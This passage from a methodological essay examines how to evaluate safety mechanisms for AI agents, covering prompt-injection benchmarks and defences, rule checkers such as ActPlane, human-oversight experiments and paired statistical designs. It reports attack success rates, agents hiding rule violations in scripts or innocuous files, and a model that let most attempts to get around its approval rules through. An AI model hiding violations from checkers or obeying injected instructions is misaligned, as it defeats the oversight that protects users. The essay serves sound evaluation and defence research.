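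A rule that used past activity had an advantage when the recordings contained useful history. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general rule on payments with one that flags a payment only if the recipient has never appeared in the account's records. In banking, this reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of legitimate runs, but detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 runs with the main model, GPT-4o, but across recordings from all models the new rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 runs. It could not add any because it flags only payments that the old rule also flags.

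None of the recordings had timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test rules with time limits, such as one requiring consent within the last 24 hours. Those rules gave the intended verdict every time. The researchers say this shows only what such rules can express, and the 29.3% false alarms on other people's recordings are a good reason for that caution.

The rules weren't completely independent of the results on existing data either. The researchers chose their keyword lists in advance, but then found two errors in how the software matched them. Correcting these errors raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%. The corrections look justified, but researchers are probably more likely to search for errors when results disappoint them.

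Like other logs of runs without a gate, the recordings also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

### Public benchmarks that are too easy

Independent tests are of limited use if nearly any sensible mechanism passes them. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple defence on four public benchmarks. A language model rewrites each tool result to remove anything that looks like a hidden instruction before the agent receives it. This model had the same prompt on every benchmark.

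| Benchmark (agent: GPT-4o) | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, with rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% |
| tau-bench with added attacks | 56.1% | 0% |
| InjecAgent (basic attacks) | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% |

The last two rows contradict the abstract's claim of perfect security on all four benchmarks, but the defence clearly leaves little room for improvement on three of them. A much more elaborate mechanism could at best match it on those three, and readers would learn almost nothing from its perfect score about whether the extra complexity was worthwhile.

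Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the remaining attacks on Agent Security Bench partly to the benchmark, which adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let an undefended agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. Most of the danger that a defence could prevent on this benchmark therefore came from the test's design, and a mechanism could show a large benefit by preventing it.

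The benchmarks also differ in whether they can show that a mechanism makes an agent worse at ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, rewriting lowered the task completion rate from 83.0% to 74.1%, although the runs varied enough that the size of the drop is uncertain. InjecAgent doesn't measure task completion, so a defence that deleted every tool result would score very well on it. Agent Security Bench does measure completion, but an agent can get full marks by calling every available tool.

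Public benchmarks are not always independent of the people who use them. The original tau-bench has no attacks, so Bhagwatkar and colleagues added some with a framework that several of these researchers had helped write. All four results come from fixed sets of attacks, so they may not hold against new ones.

### Why researchers construct violations

Reddy and colleagues argue that without tasks that tempt an agent to break the rules, there may be nothing to measure. This is a good answer to the complaint that researchers choose tasks to suit their checks. They looked for a second benchmark for their gates and found none that met their conditions. On BFCL, a benchmark of function calls, a gate never fired in 200 tasks. In a trial on WorkBench, a set of cooperative office tasks that had seemed promising, only one of five gates fired.

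Researchers in this position have to construct violations, so their results don't show how often the gate would have a violation to stop in real work, as in the earlier example with too many risky tasks. Even the full set of 50 airline tasks comes from a benchmark meant to provoke violations, so a real airline should expect a gain of 12 points only if its customers and agents cause violations about as often as those in the benchmark.

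### Keeping the rules and the tests apart

Constructed tests can still be independent of the rules. In *blind task writing*, the person or model that writes the tasks receives a description of the work but not the checker's rules, the language they are written in, or the list of systems under test. The writer then can't favour violations that the rules happen to describe. Researchers can also hide the tests from whoever writes the rules.

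*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that enforces rules inside the operating system, where it can detect an action even if the agent hides it in a script. The researchers studied the instructions that 64 software projects give to coding agents and built a benchmark of 38 rules, such as running the tests before saving a change to the project's history. For each rule, they prepared five labelled runs, two that comply and three that violate it. A separate AI agent translated the plain-language rules for ActPlane and for most of the systems it was compared with, without access to the labelled runs.

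ActPlane handled 75.8% of the 190 runs correctly, while three competing systems handled 45% to 49%. Some rules were too narrow and missed violations, and others were so broad that they blocked legitimate work. One would expect these errors from blind translation, so they make ActPlane's score more believable.

The researchers then showed the translating agent the violations that ActPlane had failed to resolve and let it revise the relevant rules once. Detection rose from 77.2% to 94.7%, which gives a rough idea of how much a rule writer can gain from seeing the tests. Some of the improvement may carry over to new cases. But the researchers reran only the runs with missed violations, so they didn't test the revised rules on unseen violations or check whether those rules blocked more legitimate work.

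Blinding also leaves the mix of tasks unchanged. Of the three violations written for each rule, one is a direct action, one runs through a script, and one is hidden behind a file that looks harmless. The competing systems did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations and on compliant runs, but the three that check prompts or tool calls caught almost none of the hidden ones. ActPlane's lead therefore depends on how often real agents break rules indirectly. Zheng and colleagues base the three types on observed behaviour, but they chose to include equal numbers of each, and a benchmark with mostly direct violations would show a smaller lead.

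The ActPlane evaluation also used OpenAgentSafety, an outside benchmark of 361 workplace tasks that cannot be completed without doing something unsafe. A model wrote rules for each task from its description alone, with no access to the scoring or to earlier runs. ActPlane prevented 78 of the 106 unsafe outcomes that occurred without it, but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. Many of the task descriptions named the files or commands involved in the unsafe action. Real office requests seldom do that, so rules written from them would probably prevent fewer unsafe outcomes.

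For ordinary programming work, Zheng and colleagues used 21 of OctoBench's 217 tasks, those with at least one instruction that ActPlane could enforce. With ActPlane, the score for following the user's request rose by 9.9 points on these tasks. They disclose this selection rule, and it makes sense for testing whether enforcement helps where it applies. If ActPlane had no effect on the other 196 tasks, its average gain over the whole benchmark would be about 1 point.

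## Studies in which people supervise agents or choose the tasks

The choice of tasks affects how well people supervise an agent, as well as how much there is to catch. People may become suspicious after a few traps and bored after an hour without incident, whereas a rule checker applies the same rules throughout. In some experiments the participants also choose the tasks, so the researchers don't fully control the selection.

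### Sixteen websites, each with a trap

A dark pattern is a website design that manipulates its users, such as a pre-ticked box that agrees to data sharing. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether supervising an agent protects people against such designs. They built 16 websites in the style of Amazon, Instagram and YouTube, and put one dark pattern in each. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, on eight. They supervised by watching a recording of Operator doing each task, which they could pause, let run on (which counted as approval) or skip (which counted as disagreement). The researchers didn't tell participants that the study was about dark patterns.

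Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in their results avoidance was higher in 10, tied at 100% in four, and lower in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, and one of the two declines is a difference of one person.

The baseline is a person working alone, so the experiment tests whether using a supervised agent is safer than doing the job oneself. It doesn't isolate what the supervisor adds, which would require a comparison with the agent alone. The researchers had earlier run Operator by itself on the same tasks. It avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Averaging the published avoidance rates over these two groups gives a different picture of the benefit:

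| Tasks | Person alone | Person supervising |
|---|---|---|
| 11 that Operator had handled by itself | 90% | 98% |
| 5 on which Operator had stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |
| All 16 | 72% | 85% |

If the recordings resembled the earlier runs, participants could do well on the first 11 tasks by letting the recording play, so most of the evidence about human judgement would come from five tasks.

Participants also avoided many dark patterns without recognising them. They often ended a task because Operator did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This caution did not worsen their results, because every website had a dark pattern and there were no harmless tasks to interrupt by mistake.

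Tang and colleagues took the 16 patterns from a published classification and left out nine others because they overlapped, did not suit a short experiment, or were hard to measure in a standard way. These criteria are sensible, but they probably excluded designs that wear people down over weeks.

### Defects that pass the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's first attempt was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and had a defect that the checks did not detect in the other two.

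Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), but the rate ranged from 8% on one task (about one person in 12) to 75% on another (about nine in 12). The easiest defect was in a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had not noticed this spread in their pilot sessions, which suggests that even careful designers can't easily predict how noticeable a planted error will be. With a different handful of tasks, the researchers could have found that people miss nearly all defects or catch most of them.

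Participants also learned during the experiment to suspect traps in the tasks, which few people have equally good reason to do at work. After three tasks they saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice may explain some of the rise, but one participant said that seeing the results made them suspect "there might be a trap in the questions" and check more thoroughly.

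The order of the tasks may have mattered too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people saw the tasks in the second order, so Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive. If it holds up, a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly, and a test with frequent failures will overstate how carefully they check during a long run of good work.

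An experiment can also make people less careful than they would be at work. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and therefore deserved less effort.

### When problems are rare

People who search images for targets miss a larger share of them when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Real targets can be even rarer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened for breast cancer. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports it in radiologists and airport security officers, as well as in drivers looking for road hazards.

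People may miss rare targets for at least two reasons. They may get into the habit of responding "nothing there" too quickly, or they may stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, favour the second explanation after testing 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches.

This creates a problem that the earlier covariance formula does not cover. The formula assumes each task has a fixed effect, d(t), so reweighting the results can correct for a sample with too many risky tasks. But with a human supervisor, the effect on one task depends on the tasks around it.

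Suppose a supervisor catches 80% of violations in a session where half the actions are violations. If only one action in 100 is a violation in real use, reweighting predicts that the supervisor will catch 0.8 violations per 100 actions. But if rarity raises the miss rate from 20% to 80%, the supervisor will catch only 0.2. The experimenters can't find this error by reanalysing the session, because it had no long stretches without violations.

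The fourfold increase can't serve as a correction factor for agent experiments. Participants in the Python study already missed 61% of silent defects, so their miss rate can't quadruple, and supervising agents also differs from searching images. *Use-inspired basic research* distinguishes images that stay visible until the observer moves on from brief signals that the observer has to notice in time. Reviewing an agent's finished work is more like the first, and watching it act is more like the second. In both cases, people are more likely to miss an item when such items are rare, so the direction of the error is easier to predict than its size. The closest evidence from agents is Anthropic's test with planted commands, in which people stopped fewer of the commands as a session went on.

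A session full of planted problems is still useful for showing which problems people can recognise when they are fairly alert. It may also show which of two displays helps them more, unless one display helps only people who are already paying attention. But people probably catch a larger share of problems in such a session than they would in a long, mostly uneventful job.

It has proved difficult to help people catch rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including slowing responses and adding a second searcher. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and it also increased false alarms. An experiment with frequent traps and feedback between rounds may unintentionally have a similar effect on its participants.

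### Oversight before the agent starts

In both experiments, supervision starts after someone has given the agent its task. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they oversee agents, and found that much of the oversight happens earlier. The developers set limits in advance, for example by listing things the agent must never delete. They drafted plans with the agent and split large jobs into small, testable pieces. They rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because the pieces were small, and they talked most about reviewing the result.

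An experiment in which people watch an agent therefore measures the kind of oversight these developers used least. A fixed task also prevents people from splitting up the work or deciding how much attention it deserves. One developer read and approved every line in serious software projects, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on prototypes. Some research is narrow by design, such as *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which concentrates on how people locate and define errors.

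The interviews suggest that the silent defects in the Python study were realistic in one respect. Some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, a habit that would let a silent defect through. However, 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. The interviews can show that a form of oversight exists, but not how common it is or how well it works.

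*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four strategies with 48 participants in a live web environment. The strategies differed in how people delegated work to the agent and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but participants' success at correcting such actions once they became visible did not improve as much.

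This pattern fits the developers' view that planning reduces the need for later repairs. It doesn't necessarily mean that planning does little for people's judgement, because the first result covers everything the agent did, while the second covers only the problematic actions that the plan failed to prevent.

Suppose that without a plan an agent takes 10 obvious problematic actions and 10 subtle ones, and that people correct 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, for a total of 10 out of 20, or 50%. If a plan prevents eight of the obvious actions and two of the subtle ones, people who correct each kind at the same rate as before will correct an average of 3.2 of the remaining 10, or 32%. The correction rate falls even though the number of uncorrected actions drops from 10 to 6.8. Counting uncorrected actions over all the work avoids this problem, as does Yan's count of blocked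 overreach over all seven actions.

A disadvantage of the live setting is that the agent can act differently each time, so supervisors may face different problems even if they start with the same task. Tang's recordings showed every supervisor the same agent behaviour on a given task.

### Developers who kept tasks back

METR's experiments with software developers provide the clearest documented case of participants selecting tasks. The experiments measure whether AI tools save time, and neither arm has a mechanism for catching an agent's errors, so they test AI assistance rather than oversight. But the way participants selected tasks would also be a problem in an oversight experiment.

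The developers worked on their own open-source projects. They submitted a description of each task they intended to do, and METR then randomly assigned the task to be done with or without AI. The developers recorded how long each task took. The first experiment ran from February to June 2025. The second began that August with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first, and covered more than 800 tasks.

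| Experiment and group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The early result is a slowdown. The later results point towards a speedup, but both intervals include no effect.

METR believes the later figures understate the benefit of AI. Developers had become more reluctant to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without AI, so the most enthusiastic users were probably missing. Among participants surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble recording how long each task took, which also makes the figures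 less reliable.

METR's argument about the direction of the error depends on whether developers can tell where AI helps most. If they withheld tasks on which they only imagined a large benefit, the estimate might be about right. METR's earlier study gives some reason to doubt that developers can tell, because it found that their estimates of their own speedup could be quite unreliable.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis, partially tests METR's explanation. It divides the tasks using developers' predictions, made before each assignment, of how long the task would take with and without AI. The estimated speedup was 12% on tasks where developers expected AI to save at least an hour, 5% on the others, and 6% overall. This is only weak support for METR's explanation. TFD gives no confidence intervals and chose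 the one-hour threshold after some experimentation, partly because higher thresholds tended to produce larger differences.

Even if the 12% figure is correct and half of all tasks were missing, the overall average speedup would rise only from 6% to 9%. The average could be much larger only if the missing tasks were unlike most of those submitted. One developer did describe avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. If one task in 10 were like that and the rest had a 6% speedup, the average reduction per task would be about 14%. Nobody knows how common such tasks are. TFD's rough adjustment, which deliberately favors large speedups, gives 20%.

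### What random assignment protects

METR assigned tasks at random after developers submitted them, so the comparison was initially fair for submitted tasks, but it provided no information about the tasks developers withheld. Unfinished tasks can bias the comparison even for submitted tasks, because some developers were less likely to complete tasks assigned to the arm without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks in that arm.

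Suppose AI has no effect on speed, and each arm receives 40 tasks that take two hours and 10 that take 20 hours. The average is 5.6 hours in both arms. If developers in the arm without AI abandon half of the long tasks, the average for their finished tasks falls to four hours. AI then appears to make work take 40% longer, only because developers with AI finished more of the long tasks.

According to TFD, METR's analysis appears to adjust for how long developers had expected each task to take without AI. If those predictions were accurate, the adjustment would remove much of the error in this example, but it would not help with tasks that developers abandoned because they were harder than expected.

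A more general protection is to keep every assigned task in its original arm and choose an outcome that can also be measured for unfinished tasks, such as whether the developer completed the task within a week. However, this outcome gives less information about how many hours AI saves.

An experiment on oversight could make the mechanism look better than it is if people withhold tasks. If an office tested an approval step on requests that staff volunteered, the staff might withhold urgent ones for which waiting would be most harmful. The experiment would then underestimate the harm from delay.

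### METR's alternatives

METR lists six ways to continue the research. It states the weaknesses of questionnaires and of assigning each developer to a single arm, and the other designs have fairly predictable drawbacks.

| Design | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | Developers are more likely to accept working without AI | Higher pay costs more, and a short burst of work may not be typical |
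| Records of real AI use | They include work that developers would not submit to an experiment | People choose when to use AI, so the groups may differ from the start |
| Questionnaires, combined with studies of how people spend their time | They can cover withheld tasks | People judge their own speedup poorly |
| Fixed tasks | Developers can't withhold tasks | The tasks are no longer the developers' own work |
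| Tests of agents working alone | No participant can refuse a task or drop out | They measure what agents can do alone, not how much time they save a developer |
| Random assignment of whole developers to use AI for everything or nothing | It reduces some of the selection of individual tasks | More developers may refuse to take part, and the estimate is less precise |

The last design could also bring back a problem that METR's original method avoided. If developers chose their tasks after learning whether they could use AI, those without it might choose easier ones, and the tasks in each arm would no longer be comparable. To prevent this, the experimenters would need to collect each developer's task list before revealing the assignment, and then track every task on it.

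## Running every arm on the same tasks

Software agents can't hold tasks back as METR's developers did, so researchers can run every arm on the same list of tasks. This removes the baseline gap, the part of a measured difference that comes from giving the arms different tasks. It also makes the estimate more precise, because differences in difficulty between tasks largely cancel out.

### Setting up the comparison

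Suppose the office engineers run their 100 requests with and without the approval step. They finalize the list of requests before the first run. Before each run they restore the mailbox and the customer database, since an agent in the second arm can't cancel an order that an agent in the first arm has already cancelled. Both arms use the same model, instructions, tools and time limit. The same program scores every run from the final state of the database, with no information about which arm the run came from.

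Configuring the computers that run the tasks differently can shift coding scores by several percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). For version 4.0 of the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench, its makers first ran the tasks with generous time, processing power and memory, then chose limits that did not affect the scores.

An equal budget is harder to define when the mechanism uses resources. A second agent that reviews every action uses time and tokens. If one limit covers both agents, the reviewer may leave the first agent too little to finish its work. If the reviewer gets its own budget, any gain may come mostly from the extra computing rather than the reviewing. A third arm can separate the two explanations by giving an unreviewed agent the same total budget as the reviewed pair, for example to make a second attempt.

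The engineers should also interleave the arms. If they run the whole baseline on Monday and the approval arm on Tuesday, an overnight change to the model will look like an effect of the approval step. If they instead run each request in both arms before moving to the next, such a change will affect both arms.

One run per task is rarely enough to compare arms. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. If each arm runs each task only once, a gain of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

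Every arm needs the same rule for incomplete runs. *ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026) ran a simulated robot agent 400 times, and three runs lacked complete results because the simulator's sessions expired. It counted all three as failures, for a success rate of 14.0%, and reported the rate without them (14.1%) only as a diagnostic. The choice hardly matters there, but it could matter in a comparison if the mechanism slows the agent and causes more sessions to expire.

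Comparing the baseline with itself is an easy way to check the whole set-up. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) runs this kind of null test on two samples from the same model. If two identical arms differ by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the experiment.

### When people take part

An agent can start each run with no memory of the last one. As Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, people can't completely forget their previous thoughts. A supervisor who has already caught a wrongly addressed email will probably look for it the second time, so the same person can't do the same task in both arms.

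*Counterbalancing* avoids this problem by splitting the tasks into two lists and having each group use the mechanism on a different list. Suppose people score 60 on list A and 70 on list B without the mechanism, practice adds 6 points in the second session, and the mechanism adds 10.

| | First session | Second session | Score with mechanism minus score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | List A with mechanism: 70 | List B without: 76 | −6 |
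| Group 2 | List A without: 60 | List B with mechanism: 86 | +26 |

The easier list and the practice raise the mechanism's estimated effect in one group and lower it by the same amount in the other. Averaging the two estimates, −6 and +26, cancels these errors and gives the correct effect of 10, which neither group gives by itself.

The cancellation fails if one arm changes how people behave in the next. Suppose Group 1 learns from the approval step to check addresses, and the habit adds 4 points to its second session. Group 1 then scores 80 on list B, and the estimated benefit falls to 8 points. The experimenters can avoid this by randomly assigning each person to only one arm and giving everyone the same tasks. They then need more participants, because differences between people no longer cancel.

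### What pairing gains

A paired comparison subtracts the baseline outcome from the outcome with the mechanism on each task, and then averages the differences. Let s1 and s0 be the standard deviations of the outcomes across tasks with and without the mechanism, r the correlation between the two sets of outcomes, and n the number of tasks. The variance of the average difference is

(s1² + s0² − 2 r s1 s0) / n

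If each arm uses a separate random sample of n tasks, the outcomes are unrelated and the term with r disappears. With both standard deviations at 0.5, a correlation of 0.6 and 100 tasks per arm, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is about 4.5 percentage points for the paired comparison and 7.1 for the unpaired one. A measured gain of 10 points would be statistically significant in the paired comparison but not in the unpaired one. The unpaired comparison would need 250 separate tasks in each arm to match the paired comparison's standard error.

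The benefit depends on r being positive, which it is if both arms tend to fail on the same tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expects a positive correlation even between unrelated language models, and so calls the gain in precision "free". The arms of a mechanism experiment usually share a model, which should make the correlation stronger. But a mechanism that helps the agent succeed on hard tasks and makes it fail on easy ones would weaken the correlation. Miller recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation. Readers can calculate the difference from the two averages, but not the standard error or the correlation.

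When each task simply succeeds or fails, the paired analysis counts the tasks on which the arms' outcomes differ. Suppose that of 200 tasks, 18 succeed only with the mechanism and 6 only without it. The gain is 12 tasks, or 6 percentage points. If the mechanism made no difference, each of these 24 tasks would be equally likely to succeed only with it or only without it. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would then be about 0.023, which is the two-sided p-value of the exact McNemar test.

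If the success rates were 66% and 60% and the experimenters treated the arms as separate samples, the p-value would be about 0.21, and they would probably report no significant effect from the same 400 runs.

### Repeated runs are not extra tasks

Running each task several times averages out the randomness in the agent's behaviour, but it provides no information about tasks that aren't on the list. Suppose the mechanism's true effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and randomness adds a standard deviation of 60 points to the difference between a single run in each arm. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the estimated average effect is 6.7 points with one run per arm and 4.2 points with four. More runs of the same tasks can't bring it below 3 points.

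If researchers run each of 100 tasks four times and treat the results as 400 separate tasks, they will calculate a standard error of 3.4 points, which is too small. With 100 runs of each task, the same mistake gives 0.7 points when the correct figure is 3.1.

Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent can make a difference look more significant than it is. In Im's retail conversations with the stronger model, the arms disagreed in 21 pairs of runs, and 17 of those favoured the agent without gates. If the pairs were independent, the p-value would be about 0.007. But they came from three runs of each of 40 tasks, so one awkward task could account for three of the 21 disagreements, and Im reports no significant effect.

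Different tasks can also be too closely related to count separately. Miller gives the example of a reading test in which many questions share a passage. Accounting for this made the standard error about three times as large. Office requests that differ only in the customer's name would have the same problem.

One solution is to treat each task, or each group of related tasks, as a single unit. In a *cluster bootstrap*, a program draws tasks at random, with repeats allowed, keeps every run of each task it draws, and recalculates the benefit from those runs. It repeats this process thousands of times, and the spread of the results gives the margin of error.

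Repeated runs are still worthwhile. Wang compared many pairs of language models and found that randomness in the answers usually added more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired test could detect a difference between two typical models only if it was at least about 11 points. Pairing lowered this threshold to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many runs lowered it to between 2 and 4.

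### Telling a coding agent its budget

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) combined most of these precautions. Companies often stop a coding agent when it has used a certain number of tokens, and the study tested whether telling the agent about the limit helps. The researchers gave an agent faulty Python programs to repair. After each attempt, the agent learned only how many hidden tests its program had passed.

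Their main experiment ran five arms on the same 136 tasks. Each arm ran every task four times with the same four seeds (numbers that initialise a model's random choices), for 544 runs per arm. The researchers ran all the arms on one task before starting the next.

| Arm | Limit enforced | Sentence added to instructions | Runs that repaired the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | None | 73.5% |
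| Stated only | No | The limit | 76.5% |
| Silent | Yes | None | 53.5% |
| Placebo | Yes | A neutral sentence | 60.7% |
| Announced | Yes | The limit | 57.9% |

The placebo arm used a neutral sentence, about as long as the one announcing the limit, that described the task as part of a batch of automated repair evaluations. Without this arm, the researchers would have found that announcing the limit raised the repair rate by a significant 4.4 points over the silent limit. But the neutral sentence raised it by 7.2 points. The announced limit did 2.8 points worse than the placebo (95% interval −6.2 to +0.7), so there is no sign that the information about the budget helped.

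When a mechanism works by adding text to an agent's instructions, as a written policy does, comparing it with unchanged instructions may therefore measure the effect of adding any sentence at all. However, Nabi and colleagues tried only one placebo sentence, and its reference to an evaluation may itself have changed how the agent worked.

Running both arms on the same tasks also narrowed the interval. With 544 independent, unpaired runs in each arm, it would have been about −8.6 to +3.0. The researchers' interval was narrower than that even though they used a cluster bootstrap, which treats each task's four runs as a group. An unpaired experiment would have needed nearly three times as many runs to be as precise.

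The researchers chose the tasks by fixed rules. HumanEvalFix, a public benchmark, has 164 Python tasks. Before running any model, they set aside the 28 whose numbers were divisible by six for development and kept the other 136 for the main experiment. They checked that each reference solution passed its tests and each faulty program failed at least one. They split 31 programs from another benchmark, QuixBugs, in a similar way, and dropped two because the reference solutions took longer than the 20-second limit. None of these rules depended on how the agent performed, so the researchers could not pick tasks that favoured one of the sentences.

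The researchers chose conditions in which a budget would matter. In a pilot with more detailed feedback, the agent succeeded in 26 of 27 runs, mostly in a single call, so they reduced the feedback. They then set the limit at roughly the cost of two attempts. This makes sense, because they couldn't learn much from a limit that the agent never reached. But the 20-point loss from the baseline under the silent limit applies to a limit that tight, and a company with a looser one should expect a smaller loss.

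The gap between the baseline and the placebo arm also grew, from about 16 points to 25, when the researchers renamed the functions in 46 of the tasks. These figures come from few runs, but they suggest that even small changes to a task can affect the size of a benefit or drawback.

Nabi and colleagues fixed their protocol on 5 August 2026 and logged later changes. They had planned to run the main test with a stronger model on faults in whole software projects, but they had no money for cloud computing. So they made HumanEvalFix the main test, before running any model on it. They also replaced their first rule for setting limits, because it set them too low for even one model call on seven of the 11 QuixBugs development tasks. They never ran the regression they had planned as the main analysis, and used the protocol's fallback instead. They say they made each change to the settings before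 looking at any results it could affect. They did not deposit the protocol with an outside registry, so readers have to take their word for the dates.

### Arms that draw their own tasks

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) used similar but not identical tasks in each arm. The experiment tested whether a second agent is likely to fail on the same tasks as the first. One agent passed its work to another, and a program checked whether each had followed its rules. The first agent ran on the same model in every arm. The second used that model in one arm, a different model from the same company in another, and a model from another company in the third.

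A generator produced retail and finance tasks, using a fixed formula to choose each one from its identifier. The identifier included the arm's name, so the same position on the list gave a different task in each arm. Leaving the name out would have kept the tasks identical across arms.

The mistake is unlikely to have affected the main result. Nothing made the generator give easier tasks to any particular arm, so the separate draws add random error but no systematic bias. The random error shrinks with more tasks per arm.

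Suppose 30% of generated tasks are risky, and an agent commits a violation on 40% of those and none of the others. If two arms each draw 20 tasks, the difference in how many risky tasks they receive typically creates a gap of about 6 percentage points in their baseline violation rates. An experimenter could easily mistake that gap for the effect of a mechanism. With 2,000 tasks per arm, the gap is about 0.6 points.

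Bhardwaj and colleagues used 6,000 tasks in each main arm. The first agent, which was the same throughout, failed on 39.4%, 39.3% and 37.9% of them, so the samples were about equally difficult. When both agents used the same model, they both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one failed. When they used different models, they both failed on 74% or 79% of such tasks. Random differences between 6,000-task samples can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

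Two further, smaller arms were each supposed to have 2,000 tasks. One ended up with 635 usable results, mainly because the model returned 1,352 empty responses. If empty responses were more common on tasks that the model would have failed, the remaining tasks are a biased selection, and running more tasks wouldn't remove the bias. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat this arm's result only as an indication of direction. The other arm lost 99 results, nearly all to the provider's rate limits, which probably had little to do with the tasks.

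They also ran the arms one after another over about four hours, and say they would interleave them next time. One of their secondary experiments, in which three agents worked separately, included a partial check on this because two of the agents used the same model in every arm. If the tasks or the provider had changed much between arms, the rate at which those two agents failed together should have changed too. None of 15 comparisons showed a significant difference, although a small change could have gone undetected.

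*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) uses both shared and unshared tasks. Jing built a system in which separate components propose, check and carry out an agent's actions, and tested eight versions of it. On 117 attacks, a simple rule checker blocked 64 that succeeded when the agent acted directly, and no attack succeeded only with the checker. Jing also reran 88 attacks with and without a real sandbox, which limits the files an agent can change. Removing the sandbox let 45 more attacks through, and none succeeded only with the sandbox. Because each comparison used the same attacks, differences in difficulty can't explain these results.

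Jing also compared the system with language models that were only instructed to require approval for dangerous actions. Jing tested these models on a sample of 150 of the 313 cases. Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 attempts to get around the rules (90%), while the full system let through 9 of 117 (8%). The model failed to carry out 1 of 30 harmless actions, compared with 6 of 54 for the system. Jing calls this comparison only "directional" and does not test it for significance.

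That caution matters more for the harmless actions, where 1 in 30 and 6 in 54 could easily differ by chance. The gap in blocked attacks is so large that different samples are unlikely to explain it. Even the eight versions did not always share tasks. One accepted only structured requests, so it faced 18 of the 117 attacks and let through 22% of them. A more complete version faced all 117 and let through 31%. Because the sets of attacks differed, these percentages don't show that the extra safeguards did harm.

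### A shared list can still be the wrong list

Running both arms on the same tasks does not correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. In the earlier example of a benchmark with too many risky tasks, both arms ran every task, and the mechanism still appeared to prevent 24 violations per 100 tasks when the true figure was 3.

The same problem can reverse the ranking of two mechanisms. Suppose one checker stops 90% of direct violations and 20% of those hidden in scripts, and another stops 70% of both. On a shared task list with equal numbers of each kind, the first stops 55% of violations and the second stops 70%. But if 90% of real violations are direct, the first would stop 83% of them and the second still 70%. Pairing the results and running each task more often would only make the experimenters more confident in the wrong choice.

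## Choosing tasks by a stated rule and reporting the choice

If every arm runs on the same list of tasks, the experimenters still have to choose those tasks. No single rule for choosing them suits every experiment, but if the experimenters write their rule down and follow it, readers can work out which claims the results support.

### Ways to draw the list

The most direct method is to sample at random from a log of real use. Suppose the office engineers have a log of 5,000 requests that staff sent to the agent over three months. A random sample of 100 will contain different kinds of request in roughly the right proportions, including kinds the engineers would never have thought to write. But it may miss rare kinds. If 2% of requests involve payments, there is a 13% chance that the sample contains none.

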